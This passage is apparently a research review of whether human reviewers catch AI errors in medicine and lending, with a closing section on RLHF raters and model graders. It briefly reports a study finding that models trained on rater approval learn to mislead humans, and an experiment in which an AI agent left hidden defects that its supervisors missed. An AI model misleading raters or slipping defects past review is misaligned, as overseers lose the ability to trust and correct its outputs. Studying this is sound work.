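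In the first block, participants using the AI were right 81% of the time, which was worse than the AI alone. In the later blocks they did better than the AI, so they must have rejected some of its mistakes, but they did worse than they had without it. Their accuracy fell to 58% by the last block.

Because the AI was always wrong in the last block, participants' 58% accuracy there means they caught 58% of its errors. Tossing a coin would have caught 50%. In the first block, the AI was right 90% of the time but participants were right only 81% of the time, so they must have wrongly overridden between 10% and 21% of its correct answers, depending on how many of its errors they caught.

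The researchers expected people to do better if they made their own judgement before seeing the recommendation, but found no sign of this. In the last block, people who judged first were right 52% of the time, compared with 65% for those who saw the recommendation first. With only 24 people in each group, that gap may be partly chance.

One clue to the reason is that people who judged first became less confident in their initial answers as the AI got worse, even though those answers were as accurate as before. They seem to have doubted themselves more than the AI. For any single recording, that was reasonable given what they had been told. Suppose a doctor is right 80% of the time and believes that the AI is right 96% of the time. If their errors are independent, the AI should be right in 86% of their disagreements. But the number of disagreements should have worried this doctor, because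 they would disagree on about two in ten recordings with a working AI and eight in ten with one that is always wrong.

Afterwards, only six of the 48 participants (12.5%) reported a decline unprompted, and 18 (37.5%) reported one when the researchers asked specifically about changes in the system.

The paper calls all the participants physicians, but 18 were final-year medical students and only 11 were experienced doctors. Experience made no measurable difference to the results, although a difference could easily go undetected in a sample this small. The model also failed abruptly, whereas a real model would probably decline more slowly or fail only for some patients, which would be harder to notice. However, a doctor in a clinic could examine the patient instead of relying on one recording.

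### Following a wrong suggestion

*Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study of 27 radiologists in which experience did matter. They rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for how suspicious an image looks, and saw suggested ratings that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

The table shows how often the radiologists gave the correct rating. The last column gives the AI error rate above which their review would reduce errors.

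| Radiologists | Correct when the AI was right | Correct when the AI was wrong (catch rate) | Break-even error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 51% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 43% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 28% |

An inexperienced radiologist would reduce errors only if the AI were wrong more than half the time. The study's break-even rates are probably too high for real screening, because it counted a one-point difference on the scale as an error, and experts can reasonably differ by that much. The readings also had no consequences for patients. But experience mattered a great deal, since the very experienced radiologists caught more than twice as many errors as the inexperienced ones.

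An AI system can also mislead a doctor by marking nothing. *Augmentation or erosion?* covers another study, in which ten British breast-screening readers looked at 60 examinations with and without AI. For cancers the AI missed, the readers' median detection rate fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it. They apparently took the lack of a mark as a sign that the image was normal. The study was small, and the researchers deliberately included many AI errors.

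Language models explain their answers, and training might help doctors question those explanations. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, 44 doctors in Pakistan had 75 minutes to work through six written cases. All had taken a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. They could choose whether to consult GPT-4o's recommendations, and NEJM Clinician reports that about 70% did. For half the doctors, the researchers had put serious errors into the recommendations for three of the cases.

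Doctors given flawed advice scored 73% on average, compared with 85% for those given error-free advice. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 points (95% confidence interval 8 to 20). The effect of a wrong recommendation was probably larger, because both groups had good advice on three of the six cases. If they did equally well on those, the loss on the three flawed cases was about 28 points.

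But the trial had no group that worked without AI, so the gap combines the harm from bad advice with the help that the other doctors got from good advice. If these doctors would have scored 79% unaided, only half of the gap would be harm. The trial also can't show whether the training made any difference, since everyone had taken it.

Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu object that the result is just the ordinary effect of wrong information. A doctor who reads a mistaken referral letter would presumably do worse too. *Augmentation or erosion?* cites an experiment that gives this some support. Doctors received the same wrong advice, which they believed came from either an AI or a human expert, and their accuracy fell by a similar amount in both cases.

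The objection may well be right, but it doesn't make the doctor a better safeguard, since the error reaches the patient either way. It matters more for choosing a remedy. Making doctors more sceptical of machines would help if they trusted machines too much, but if they can't tell good advice from bad, it would also lead them to reject more of the good advice.

*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up trial, tested a way to help doctors tell correct advice from wrong advice. The 72 doctors, who had also had AI training, worked on six cases with advice from ChatGPT-5.1, again with serious errors in three. One group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a traffic light based on the average rating from three other AI models. This group scored 7.6 points higher than the doctors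 who saw only the advice (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

The trial can't separate the effects of the two cues, but only the traffic light could have shown doctors which recommendations to doubt. So the trial is evidence that other models can help doctors catch a model's errors, but not that doctors can catch them unaided. It may also overstate how well the traffic light works, because the researchers chose the errors, and the other models were probably less likely to share those errors than to share ChatGPT's own mistakes.

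Doctors may also be harder to sway in ordinary practice. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a trial in real consultations, checked whether doctors were adopting a chatbot's assessments. It found no systematic difference between the clinical notes of doctors who had the chatbot's help and those of doctors who didn't. That is reassuring, but it doesn't show that doctors noticed the chatbot's errors. If its assessments didn't affect their decisions, even the good ones made no difference, and the Kenyan trial suggested that ignoring good advice can be as much of a problem as accepting bad advice.

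### Learning from what happens to patients

Doctors who can't spot an AI's individual mistakes might still learn from patients' outcomes that it is unreliable. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) tested this in two experiments with 223 doctors. Each doctor imagined treating 60 patients with an invented disease. An AI had supposedly classified half the patients as highly sensitive to a new drug and the other half as less sensitive. For each patient, the doctor decided whether to give the drug and immediately saw whether the patient recovered.

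The labels were meaningless, because the drug worked equally well in both groups. In the second experiment it didn't work at all.

| | Experiment 1 (105 doctors) | Experiment 2 (118 doctors) |
|---|---|---|
| Patients who recovered with the drug | 70% | 70% |
| Patients who recovered without it | 20% | 70% |
| "Highly sensitive" patients given the drug | 89% | 78% |
| "Less sensitive" patients given the drug | 56% | 37% |
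| Doctors' rating of the drug for "highly sensitive" patients (0 to 100) | 70 | 68 |
| Doctors' rating for "less sensitive" patients | 51 | 47 |
| Correct rating for both groups | 50 | 0 |

The doctors thought the drug worked better for patients the AI had labelled highly sensitive. In the second experiment, they also rated a useless drug fairly highly for both groups.

Following the labels limited what the doctors could learn. In the first experiment, the average doctor left only about three of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients untreated, too few to tell how many would have recovered anyway. Luck can't explain why the doctors' ratings as a whole followed the labels. One doctor might have seen the drug do better in one group by chance, but such differences would average out over 105 doctors.

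Vinas and colleagues accept that the doctors may have had good reason to defer to the AI. The doctors knew nothing about the disease, nobody told them that the classification was experimental, and medical training teaches doctors to follow established systems unless they have a strong reason not to. In a real clinic, they would also have had the patient's history and their own knowledge. Still, the ratings were meant to reflect what the doctors had seen, and the recoveries were their only evidence about the drug.

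*Augmentation or erosion?* describes a model that hundreds of American hospitals used to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, before anyone had evaluated it independently. A later study of 38,455 hospital stays found that the model missed two-thirds of sepsis cases and that about 88% of its alerts were false. Doctors probably noticed many of the false alerts, but they had much less chance of noticing the missed cases, because those produced no alert to check and each doctor saw only a few.

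### Whether doctors lose the skill to check

Emanuel and colleagues expect doctors who rely on AI to become less skilled, which would presumably also make them worse at catching its errors. The best-known evidence of deskilling comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI software can mark possible growths on the screen during the procedure.

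A study by Budzyń and colleagues in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology* (2025) compared colonoscopies done without AI at four Polish centres before and after the centres introduced it. According to Zhou's summary in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (2025), doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 procedures in the three months before, and in 22.4% of 648 procedures in the three months after. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

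The fall is unlikely to be chance (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5 points), but the study was observational, so something else may have changed at the same time. Zhou points out that it is unclear why some patients had a colonoscopy without AI once the software was available, and that the study didn't report how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel. A larger share of patients in the second period were men, but men are more likely to have adenomas, so this should have raised the detection rate. The number of advanced adenomas found per procedure hardly changed, which suggests that the doctors mostly missed less dangerous growths, although advanced ones were too rare for this to be certain.

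Later studies haven't found the same decline. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they used AI, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. They measured the share of procedures in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

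| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group did significantly worse after AI than before, but for the experienced doctors, the confidence interval includes falls of up to 24% in the odds of finding a polyp. In the Polish study, the adjusted odds of finding an adenoma fell by 31%.

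The difference has two plausible explanations. The Polish doctors were still using AI for some of their patients when the researchers measured their unaided performance, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped, so deskilling might be real but temporary. The experienced Norwegian doctors also got no measurable benefit from the software, so they may never have relied on it.

A Japanese study casts some doubt on the first explanation. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025) followed one hospital for three years after it installed AI in half of its colonoscopy rooms. Detection in the rooms without AI didn't decline. But doctors could have improved through practice over those three years, which could hide a loss of skill.

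*Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), a letter about the Japanese study, suggests that the software may distract doctors by drawing their attention to trivial growths. In the study, doctors without AI found significantly more large adenomas and more than twice as many invasive cancers. Distraction could explain this, but the hospital didn't assign patients to rooms at random, so patients with more serious disease may have ended up in the rooms without AI. Zhou cites a review of 22 studies with more than 19,000 patients in which doctors with AI found advanced growths slightly more often, 12.7% compared with 11.5% without it.

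The evidence for lasting deskilling is therefore weak so far. Even if the Polish result is right, doctors who always have the software may still find more than they used to. In 44 randomised trials that Zhou also cites, AI raised the adenoma detection rate from 36.7% to 44.7%. The loss of skill would matter when the software was unavailable or missed a growth, leaving the doctor as the only safeguard.

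### Why rare errors are harder to catch

These experiments included many more errors than a doctor would meet at work. Some of the doctors in Pakistan received wrong advice in half of their cases, and the advice was wrong for 30% of the mammograms after the first ten. A good model makes far fewer errors, and people are worse at finding things that seldom appear.

Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, showed that radiologists missed more cancers when cancer was rare. Over nine months, they added 100 mammograms, 50 of them showing cancer, to the normal workload of 14 radiologists at an American hospital. About 1% of all the images the radiologists read in that period showed cancer. They missed 30% of the 50 added cancers. Six of them later reread the same 100 images in one session, where half showed cancer, and missed 12%. All six found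 seven of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic.

The radiologists knew that the second session was an experiment, so rarity may not explain the whole difference. But if anything they should have tried harder with patients they thought were real. People also miss more targets in laboratory studies when the targets are rare. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* (Kunar, 2022) cites one in which people missed 7% of targets that appeared half the time, 16% of those that appeared 10% of the time, and 30% of those that appeared 1% of the time. When targets are rare, people stop searching sooner and want stronger evidence before they report one.

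Radiologists who want stronger evidence before flagging an image also raise fewer false alarms. In the study by Evans and colleagues, radiologists wrongly flagged 20% of the healthy images in the clinic and 27% in the experiment, although that difference could be due to chance. Suppose a model classifies 1,000 images as normal, but 10 of them show cancer. The table shows what a radiologist checking those images would do at the clinic rates and at the experiment rates.

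| Rates from | Cancers found | Healthy women recalled |
|---|---|---|
| The experiment, where cancer was common | 8.8 | 267 |
| The clinic, where cancer was rare | 7.0 | 198 |

A hospital that measured its radiologists' catch rate in the experiment and assumed it was fixed would expect nearly two more cancers found and 69 more needless recalls than would really occur. Rarity makes reviewers more reluctant to overrule the model, which doesn't necessarily make review worse overall. In this example, it does net harm if missing a cancer is more than about 39 times as bad as a needless recall.

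Doctors can also become more dependent on the AI when a disease is rare. Kunar reports that wrong marks from detection software do more damage when cancers are rare. In one of Kunar's own experiments, people who searched each image before seeing the software's marks missed fewer cancers and raised no more false alarms. Judging first did not help in the heart-sound study. One possible reason is that a mark draws the eye away from the rest of an image, whereas a recommendation about a heart sound leaves the recording unchanged. Kunar's participants were also untrained, so radiologists might respond differently.

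People seem to be more careful after seeing an error, but perhaps not for long. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), a non-medical study, people supervised an AI agent that sometimes left hidden defects in its work. They fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came straight after an obvious failure, but only 1 of 11 when the agent had completed one task correctly in between. People who missed a defect were often highly confident that the work was fine. The numbers are small, but if vigilance fades this quickly, someone reviewing a model that errs once in 100 cases would rarely be alert when an error appeared.

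A hospital therefore can't apply the catch rate from an experiment in which the model made many errors to a model that makes few. Measuring the rate in normal work is slow, because a doctor who reviews 1,000 cases from a model with a 1% error rate will encounter only about ten errors. If the doctor catches five of them, the true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from 19% to 81%.

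## Whether bankers and loan officers improve on the model

A lender eventually learns whether each borrower repaid, so it can measure the financial value of good and bad judgement more easily than a hospital can. Researchers have used repayment records to study both whether a machine makes better lending decisions than a person and whether a person who reviews the machine's decisions improves them. Even if a machine easily outperforms loan officers overall, their review could still improve its decisions.

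### Machines against human underwriters

The largest experiment took place at an American company that buys car loans from dealers, mainly those made to people with poor credit. From the end of 2012, the company randomly sent each application to either a human underwriter or an automated system that did the same job. Jansen, Nguyen and Shams (2025) found in *Rise of the Machines* that the automated system's loans earned 10.2% more profit and had a 6.8% lower default rate. Their 2020 working paper puts the sample at 140,000 applications.

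Both figures are relative. In an early draft, *Human vs. Machine* (2020), about 23.5% of the human underwriters' loans defaulted, so a 6.8% reduction means about 16 fewer defaults per 1,000 loans.

Human underwriters and the machine did about equally well on simple, low-risk loans. As loans became riskier and more complex, the underwriters' results got much worse, while the machine's stayed fairly stable. This counts against the common idea that machines should handle routine cases and people the difficult ones.

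But some of the gap probably arose because the company paid its underwriters commission. Dealers send each application to several lenders and choose the best offer, so the underwriters had a reason to offer low prices to win more loans. According to the draft, they charged interest rates 0.44 percentage points lower than the machine did, even though their borrowers defaulted more often. The company also barred high-risk borrowers from borrowing more than 125% of the car's value. The human underwriters' loans clustered at exactly that limit, and on loans at the limit the machine's profit advantage rose to 24.7%.

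Jansen and colleagues think that both these incentives and people's limited capacity to analyse complex loans contributed, but they can't say exactly how much each did. A lender could fix the incentives by changing how it pays its staff, without replacing them. Profit is the lender's measure of success, and some of the machine's profit came from charging borrowers more.

The machine's advantage may also depend on stable conditions. *When Models Fail* (Khoei, 2025) studied American car lenders that automate more of their decisions above certain credit scores, comparing borrowers just above and just below those scores. Automated and human decisions led to similar default rates before the COVID-19 pandemic, but the automated loans did worse once it began. Human underwriters had responded by making smaller and shorter loans, and Khoei argues that they could allow for things the old data didn't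 cover, such as likely layoffs in particular industries.

Lenders didn't assign these loans at random, and the borrowers near the cut-offs had fairly good credit. Still, lenders that had automated everything also did worse than those that used both methods. During the pandemic, lenders with human underwriters sent them only a slightly larger share of applications, because the underwriters were already busy and hiring took time. These findings are a good reason for a bank to keep some people who can assess loans by themselves, but a weaker reason to have them review every loan in normal times.

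### Refused loans leave no record

It is harder to find out whether a reviewer improves on a model, because a refused applicant never gets a loan to repay or default on. Suppose a model approves 100 applicants, and a loan officer reviews the approvals and refuses 20. Of the 80 who get loans, 8 default. The table shows two possibilities that would look identical in the bank's records.

| | The officer spots bad risks | The officer picks at random |
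|---|---|---|
| Defaults among the 80 loans | 8 | 8 |
| Refused applicants who would have defaulted | 10 of 20 | 2 of 20 |
| Catch rate | 10 of 18 (56%) | 2 of 10 (20%) |
| False override rate | 10 of 82 (12%) | 18 of 90 (20%) |

On the earlier figures for a small unsecured loan, the bank loses £6,000 on a bad loan and gives up £800 by refusing a good borrower. At these figures, the first officer gains the bank £52,000 and the second loses it £2,400, but the bank can't tell which of them it employs.

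When a loan officer approves someone the model would have refused, the bank finds out whether that person repays. If the bank judges officers by these results, it will see their bad approvals but not their bad refusals, which could make officers too cautious.

One solution is to let the model decide alone for a random group of applicants. Among another 100 people like these, about 18 would default if the officer had been spotting bad risks, and about 10 if the officer had been guessing. In practice the bank would need more than 100, because luck could easily hide the difference. Jansen and colleagues' experiment used the same principle to compare people with a machine. Its data covered only the loans that the company bought, but the two methods produced similar numbers of loans, so neither seems to have looked better just by refusing more people.

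Another solution is to study reviewers who change the size or price of a loan instead of refusing it, since every borrower then has a repayment record. Researchers can also compare strict and lenient officers. If a bank assigns applications at random, the lenient officers' borrowers will include some people whom strict officers would have refused, and their repayment records show whether refusing them would have been right. Otherwise, the bank can lend to a random sample of the applicants its officers refuse, as it might to check a model's refusals.

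### What people add to a recommendation

*Machine + Man* (Costello, Down and Mehta, 2019) reports a randomised experiment with 428 companies that sell goods to other businesses on credit. The same neural network recommended credit limits to all of them. In late 2018, the researchers gave about half of the companies an on-screen slider for raising or lowering each limit to reflect their own expertise and private information. The other companies could also sometimes depart from the recommendations, but their internal rules made this harder.

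Over the next two months, late payment fell by 13% more among the companies with the slider. Nearly all the improvement came from private firms with no social media accounts. For public companies, and for private firms that used social media, the extra discretion made no measurable difference.

When several lenders were competing for a customer, discretion led to more late payments. But companies with the slider also saw a larger increase in total sales orders, so they may have knowingly accepted more risk to win business. The neural network predicted only whether customers would pay on time. Judging the companies by late payments alone might have counted a sensible commercial decision as a mistake.

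The experiment measured the effect of giving people more discretion, not the effect of involving a person at all. Two months is also a short time to judge credit decisions, and the researchers hadn't registered in advance which types of borrower they would compare. Costello sits on the advisory board of the company that supplied the model.

The American online lender LendingClub randomly selected some borrowers for verification, which let a person review the algorithm's pricing. *Second Opinions*, a 2026 study, used this random selection to compare borrowers with identical recorded credit profiles and found that those who went through human review paid significantly higher interest rates. The reviewers' changes also helped predict who would default, even after accounting for the AI's predictions.

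A higher rate can itself cause a default by making the loan harder to repay, but the study concludes that the reviewers really were better at spotting hidden risk. That doesn't show that they raised rates by the right amount. The study also suggests that some reviewers may have raised rates out of caution or to protect themselves, in which case some reliable borrowers paid more because a person had reviewed their application.

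Wang, Zhang and Lu (2025), in *The Power of Disagreement*, found that loan evaluators and an algorithm together made better decisions than either did alone, which is unusual when the algorithm is already highly accurate. They varied how much information evaluators had about each applicant and whether evaluators could see the algorithm's reasons, but didn't instruct anyone to disagree with it.

Evaluators were most useful when the algorithm's recommendation seemed to contradict its reasons, such as when it recommended refusing an applicant but listed mostly favourable facts as its main reasons. Lu explains in Arizona State University's *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* that showing evaluators the reasons made their disagreements with the algorithm more likely to be right, but not much more frequent. Evaluators who saw the reasons refused fewer good applicants without approving significantly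 more bad ones. Those who disagreed too often made decisions worse.

So the evaluators helped because they tended to disagree with the model when it was wrong. Few doctors in the experiments on wrong advice did the same, perhaps because a mistaken diagnosis usually comes with reasons that fit it.

### A lender that brought people back

At a small-business lender in China, loan officers made the lending decisions from 2016 to 2020, and an AI system made them alone from 2021 to mid-2023. Since then, officers have made the final decision after seeing the AI's recommendation. The company brought people back partly because regulators capped its interest rates at 24%, so it could no longer charge risky borrowers enough to cover likely losses. It also wanted a wider range of customers.

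Comparing profits across the three periods would be misleading because the rules and customers changed. *The Value of Man in AI + Man* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) instead uses 18,490 loans that 24 officers approved in 2024 to estimate what each would have earned if the company had followed the AI. The officer had met the applicant online for about half an hour before each decision. The average loan earned 13,153 yuan, compared with an estimated 12,109 yuan under the AI's recommendations, but the officer's changes reduced the profit in about 43% of cases.

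The AI's figure is hypothetical, and the assumptions behind it probably favour the officers. Chen and colleagues assume that borrowers would have been as likely to default on the AI's terms as on the officers'. The officers approved 27% more credit on average, and a bigger loan will usually look more profitable if its size is assumed not to affect the risk. Loan size was the main source of the officers' advantage, so the company might have gained nearly as much by setting the AI to lend more.

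The AI had also recommended refusing about 61% of these loans. Here, Chen and colleagues assume that the company would have lent the money to other people at the previous month's average interest rate. The loans that officers approved against the AI's advice were less profitable than those that both the officers and the AI approved, so the AI's warnings had some value. Hardly any borrowers failed to repay what they had borrowed, but the company pursues debts aggressively and may contact a borrower's relatives and business associates to create social pressure. A lender that can collect from almost anyone will profit from most approvals, even when the loans harm the borrower.

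Chen and colleagues' comparisons between loans are probably more reliable than their average result, because the same assumptions apply to every loan. The table converts some of their results into yuan per 10,000 lent. On average, officers added about 21 yuan per 10,000.

| Circumstance | Difference in what the officer added |
|---|---|
| The officer noted that family would support the borrower | +46 |
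| The officer explained a lawsuit or unusual cash flow | +44 |
| The officer wrote a long comment | +37 |
| The officer approved the loan during the busiest hours | −23 |
| The officer asked for information the AI had already processed | −48 |
| The officer had approved fewer loans than colleagues | −70 |
| The officer and borrower came from the same place | −100 |
| The borrower also had loans from other lenders | −147 |

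The company assigned applications to officers at random, so it was mostly luck whether an officer came from the same place as a borrower. That makes favouritism a likely explanation for the lower profits. Chen and colleagues attribute the last row to algorithm aversion, because officers should know the AI is better at complicated cases. Officers may also be worse at such cases, as the American underwriters were.

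In July 2024, the company began to base half of officers' evaluations on how many of their loans defaulted. Soft information then became more valuable and favouritism less damaging, which supports the view that better incentives can improve human judgement. But algorithm aversion and fatigue did more harm. With more at stake, officers apparently trusted their own judgement more, even when it was wrong.

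### Why soft information matters most

A model can usually learn more than a person from data they both have, so a reviewer's most lasting advantage is likely to be soft information that the model lacks. Costello and colleagues' results fit this well, since people helped only with the firms with the least public information. The Chinese officers recorded soft information in their notes, for example that a borrower's son supported the family business and might help with repayments, or that a legal dispute should end within two months.

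These findings seem to conflict with older research on prediction, in which experts did worse relative to formulas when they had conducted an interview. The loan officers may have done better because they could ask about specific gaps, such as an unexplained lawsuit, and had to write down why they departed from the recommendation. But officers may also have written more when they already had a strong case, so the notes may not have caused the better results.

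People can add more than soft information. The LendingClub reviewers seem to have interpreted the same information differently from the AI, and Wang and colleagues' evaluators noticed contradictions in its reasoning. But a developer could train a better model to do both, whereas no model can use information it hasn't been given.

Chen and colleagues trained a language model to sort the Chinese officers' comments by topic for their analysis. A lender could feed those topics into its credit model to include what officers had learned about borrowers. Officers would still interview borrowers but would no longer make the final decision. That might reduce algorithm aversion, although an officer who wanted to help someone from home could still write a flattering comment.

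### Overrides and discrimination

Soft information can also make a prejudiced decision look justified. *Unequal Uncertainty* (Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) says that most lenders' overrides are no better than random or favour groups that already have an advantage. This would be a serious objection to human review, but the study the paper cites for it isn't about lending.

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) examined judges in an American city who decided whether to release defendants before trial. When overriding an algorithm, 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm would have, and most of their overrides were no better than random. The other 10% beat the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness. They were more likely to use relevant private information and less likely to overreact to striking events. The main finding is about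 accuracy and doesn't show that overrides generally favour advantaged groups.

The study is still relevant to banks, because a court never learns how a defendant it keeps in jail would have behaved, just as a bank never learns whether a refused applicant would have repaid. Its results give banks a good reason to check how well each officer's overrides turn out. But judges don't earn commission or compete for customers, so the finding that 90% of them did worse than the model may not hold for loan officers.

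Sargeant and colleagues make a better argument about which applicants get a human decision. A model tends to be less certain about people from groups with short or incomplete credit histories. If a bank withholds uncertain predictions and leaves those cases to its staff, people from these groups will more often face a slower and less consistent process. For example, if the model is uncertain about 30% of recent immigrants but only 10% of other applicants, recent immigrants would be three times as likely to depend on an individual officer's opinion.

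Sargeant and colleagues prefer to show loan officers the prediction with a warning that it is uncertain. They accept that this may not improve decisions, since an officer could use the warning as an excuse to refuse someone the model would have approved. Their lending cases are hypothetical, so the cases don't show how often this happens.

A field experiment with an Asian microloan company gives more encouraging evidence. Lu and Zhang, in *1 + 1 > 2?*, found that evaluators made more accurate decisions with less gender bias when they had both plentiful information and the machine's explanations. The hometown results from China show that officers can also introduce their own favouritism. Whether human review makes lending fairer probably depends on what reviewers know and how the lender rewards them, so a bank would have to compare outcomes for different groups with and without review to find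 out.

### Investment advice and trust

In investment advice, a person can help customers without improving the advice. For *My Advisor, Her AI and Me*, Yang, Bauer and colleagues (2025) worked with one of Germany's largest savings banks, which was considering letting customers invest in personal loans. They built a model that recommended which loans to invest in, then gave its recommendations to bankers, who had the final say. The bankers changed the kind of advice customers received, but its average quality stayed about the same.

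The researchers then gave customers at a branch some money to invest. After the customers first chose their investments, the researchers randomly gave them either the AI's advice or advice bankers had produced with the AI, and let them choose again. Customers followed the bankers' advice more closely, especially on riskier investments, and were better off financially as a result.

A third group received the bankers' advice with no mention of AI and followed it about as closely, so customers don't seem to have thought a banker with AI gave better advice than a banker alone. A further online experiment suggested that the main reason was emotional trust in a source that included a person.

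This is a benefit, because good advice doesn't help customers who ignore it. But it comes from trust rather than from correcting errors. If the model had recommended bad investments and the bankers had not corrected them, the same trust would presumably have cost customers money. A bank that wanted only this benefit could have a banker explain the AI's advice without changing it.

### Bored reviewers

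In June 2026, the trade newspaper *American Banker* reported that bank leaders were starting to worry about "automation complacency", in which bored staff miss the mistakes of a model that is usually right (Crosman, 2026, *Another potential AI problem*). In October, it published a related warning that AI can reinforce bad decisions and make people in a bank think more alike (Campbell, 2026, *Beware the AI sycophant and 'cognitive surrender'*).

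Research on hiring suggests that better models could make the problem worse. Dell'Acqua argues in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* that people have less reason to make an effort as AI improves, so a better model can lead to worse joint decisions. Dell'Acqua tested this by hiring 181 professional recruiters to review 44 CVs. According to Yang and colleagues, recruiters who trusted a high-performing AI too much did worse at screening applicants.

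A busy hour might be enough to cancel out most of the value of review. The Chinese lender's officers approved about a quarter of their loans in two peak hours, from 10 to 11 a.m. and from 4 to 5 p.m. On the estimates above, they added about 4 yuan per 10,000 lent in those hours, compared with about 27 at other times. Chen and colleagues attribute the difference to mental fatigue, which a lender could perhaps reduce by spreading applications more evenly through the day.

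## How far human raters can judge outputs better than their own

Even a hospital that lets a model act without a doctor's approval relies on human judgement, because people graded the model's outputs during development. As models improve, these raters have to recognise good answers that they might not have reached themselves. If they can, they can keep improving a model after it has overtaken them, but otherwise the model will learn their mistakes along with their knowledge.

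### How a rating changes a model

The standard method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Raters score a model's outputs or pick the better of two. The developer then trains a second model, the reward model, to predict those ratings, because asking a person about every output would cost too much. Finally, the developer adjusts the main model until it produces outputs the reward model scores highly.

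Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, distinguish between an output being correct, a rater approving of it, and the reward model predicting that approval. The developer wants correct outputs but trains the main model on predicted approval. If most of the doctors who rate a medical model remember an outdated dose for some drug, the reward model will learn to prefer that dose and the main model will learn to recommend it.

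Developers often grade long medical answers with a rubric instead of a single score. A rubric assigns points to criteria such as "tells the patient to go to an emergency department". Another model usually checks which criteria an answer meets, and the points can then serve as the reward in training. *ClinAlign* (2026), for example, collected 7,034 medical questions and trained models on several kinds of rubric, including drafts that a model wrote and versions that doctors had revised.

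### How doctors grade medical answers

The best-known medical rubrics belong to HealthBench, a test that OpenAI released in 2025. According to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench*, OpenAI built it with 262 physicians who had practised in 60 countries. It has 5,000 conversations and 48,562 criteria, which OpenAI's GPT-4.1 uses to grade responses.

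OpenAI also collected physicians' verdicts on 34 criteria that many conversations share, to find out whether GPT-4.1 grades as physicians would. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed these 60,896 verdicts from 186 physicians. Exactly two physicians judged nearly every case, and in 22.5% of cases the physicians disagreed about whether the answer met the criterion.

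That agreement is weaker than it may sound, because physicians said "met" 77% of the time. Two people who ignored the answers and said "met" at random that often would disagree in only about 35% of cases.

The usual measure of a grader here is macro F1, which gives "met" and "not met" verdicts equal weight. A perfect grader scores 1, and one that guesses at random, saying "met" as often as the physicians do, scores about 0.5. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) repeated OpenAI's check on a sample of the verdicts, and *MeditronFO* (2026) tested both the physicians and a different model, Gemma-4-31B, as graders.

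| Grader | Macro F1 against physicians' verdicts |
|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, as OpenAI reported | 0.709 |
| GPT-4.1, independent re-run | 0.707 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.698 |
| Physicians, against each other | 0.672 |

So a model can stand in for an additional physician on these criteria. But none of the graders scores close to 1, and none could while the physicians disagree with each other so often.

Later tests changed the design. *ClinConsensus* (2026) has 2,500 Chinese cases with exactly 30 criteria each. It uses two models as graders and gives no credit to an answer that meets too few criteria. OpenAI's HealthBench Professional covers questions that clinicians ask in their work. It has 525 cases, each with its own physician-written rubric, and adjusts scores for length, as *InclusionMed* (2026) explains.

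OpenAI also had doctors answer the HealthBench Professional questions, with unlimited time and internet access, and graded them against a standard that other doctors had written. The answering doctors scored 43.7, while GPT-5.4 in OpenAI's product for clinicians scored 59.0, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks*.

Using a rubric, people can in a limited sense judge answers better than their own. A doctor may forget to mention kidney function when writing an answer, but has to think of it only once when writing a rubric, and can take ideas from colleagues. However, a rubric gives points only for what its writers thought of. If a model suggested a better treatment that none of them knew about, the answer would get no points for it and might lose some.

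### Grading in finance

The closest equivalents in finance have experts grade research reports and spreadsheets instead of loan decisions. *ICBCBench* (2026) asked experts which of two financial reports was better. For *FinResearchBench II* (2026), analysts with about ten years' experience judged whether reports met particular criteria. *FinTrace* (2026) had people score AI agents' answers from 1 to 5. All three also tested AI models as graders.

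| Benchmark | Experts or annotators with each other | Model graders with people |
|---|---|---|
| ICBCBench (share of comparisons) | 71.1% | 72.9% |
| FinResearchBench II (share of verdicts) | 81.1% | 84.8% |
| FinTrace (weighted kappa, where 1 is perfect) | 0.57 | 0.72 |

A model grader can agree with experts more often than they agree with each other just by being more consistent, without knowing anything they don't, so higher agreement doesn't show that the models have become better judges. Suppose each expert in the first row gives the most common expert verdict 82.5% of the time and departs from it at random otherwise. Two such experts would agree in 71% of comparisons. A model that always gave the most common verdict would agree with each of them 82.5% of the time, including on questions that most experts get wrong.

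Much of the skill in grading also comes from the rubric. In *FrontierFinance* (2026), a model grader's scores correlated only weakly with experts' scores without a rubric (0.204), but fairly well with one (0.627). Human graders using the rubric gave almost identical scores, with a correlation of 0.986. When they disagreed with the lead expert, it was usually about whether someone else could check and maintain the spreadsheet, and rarely about whether a number was right.

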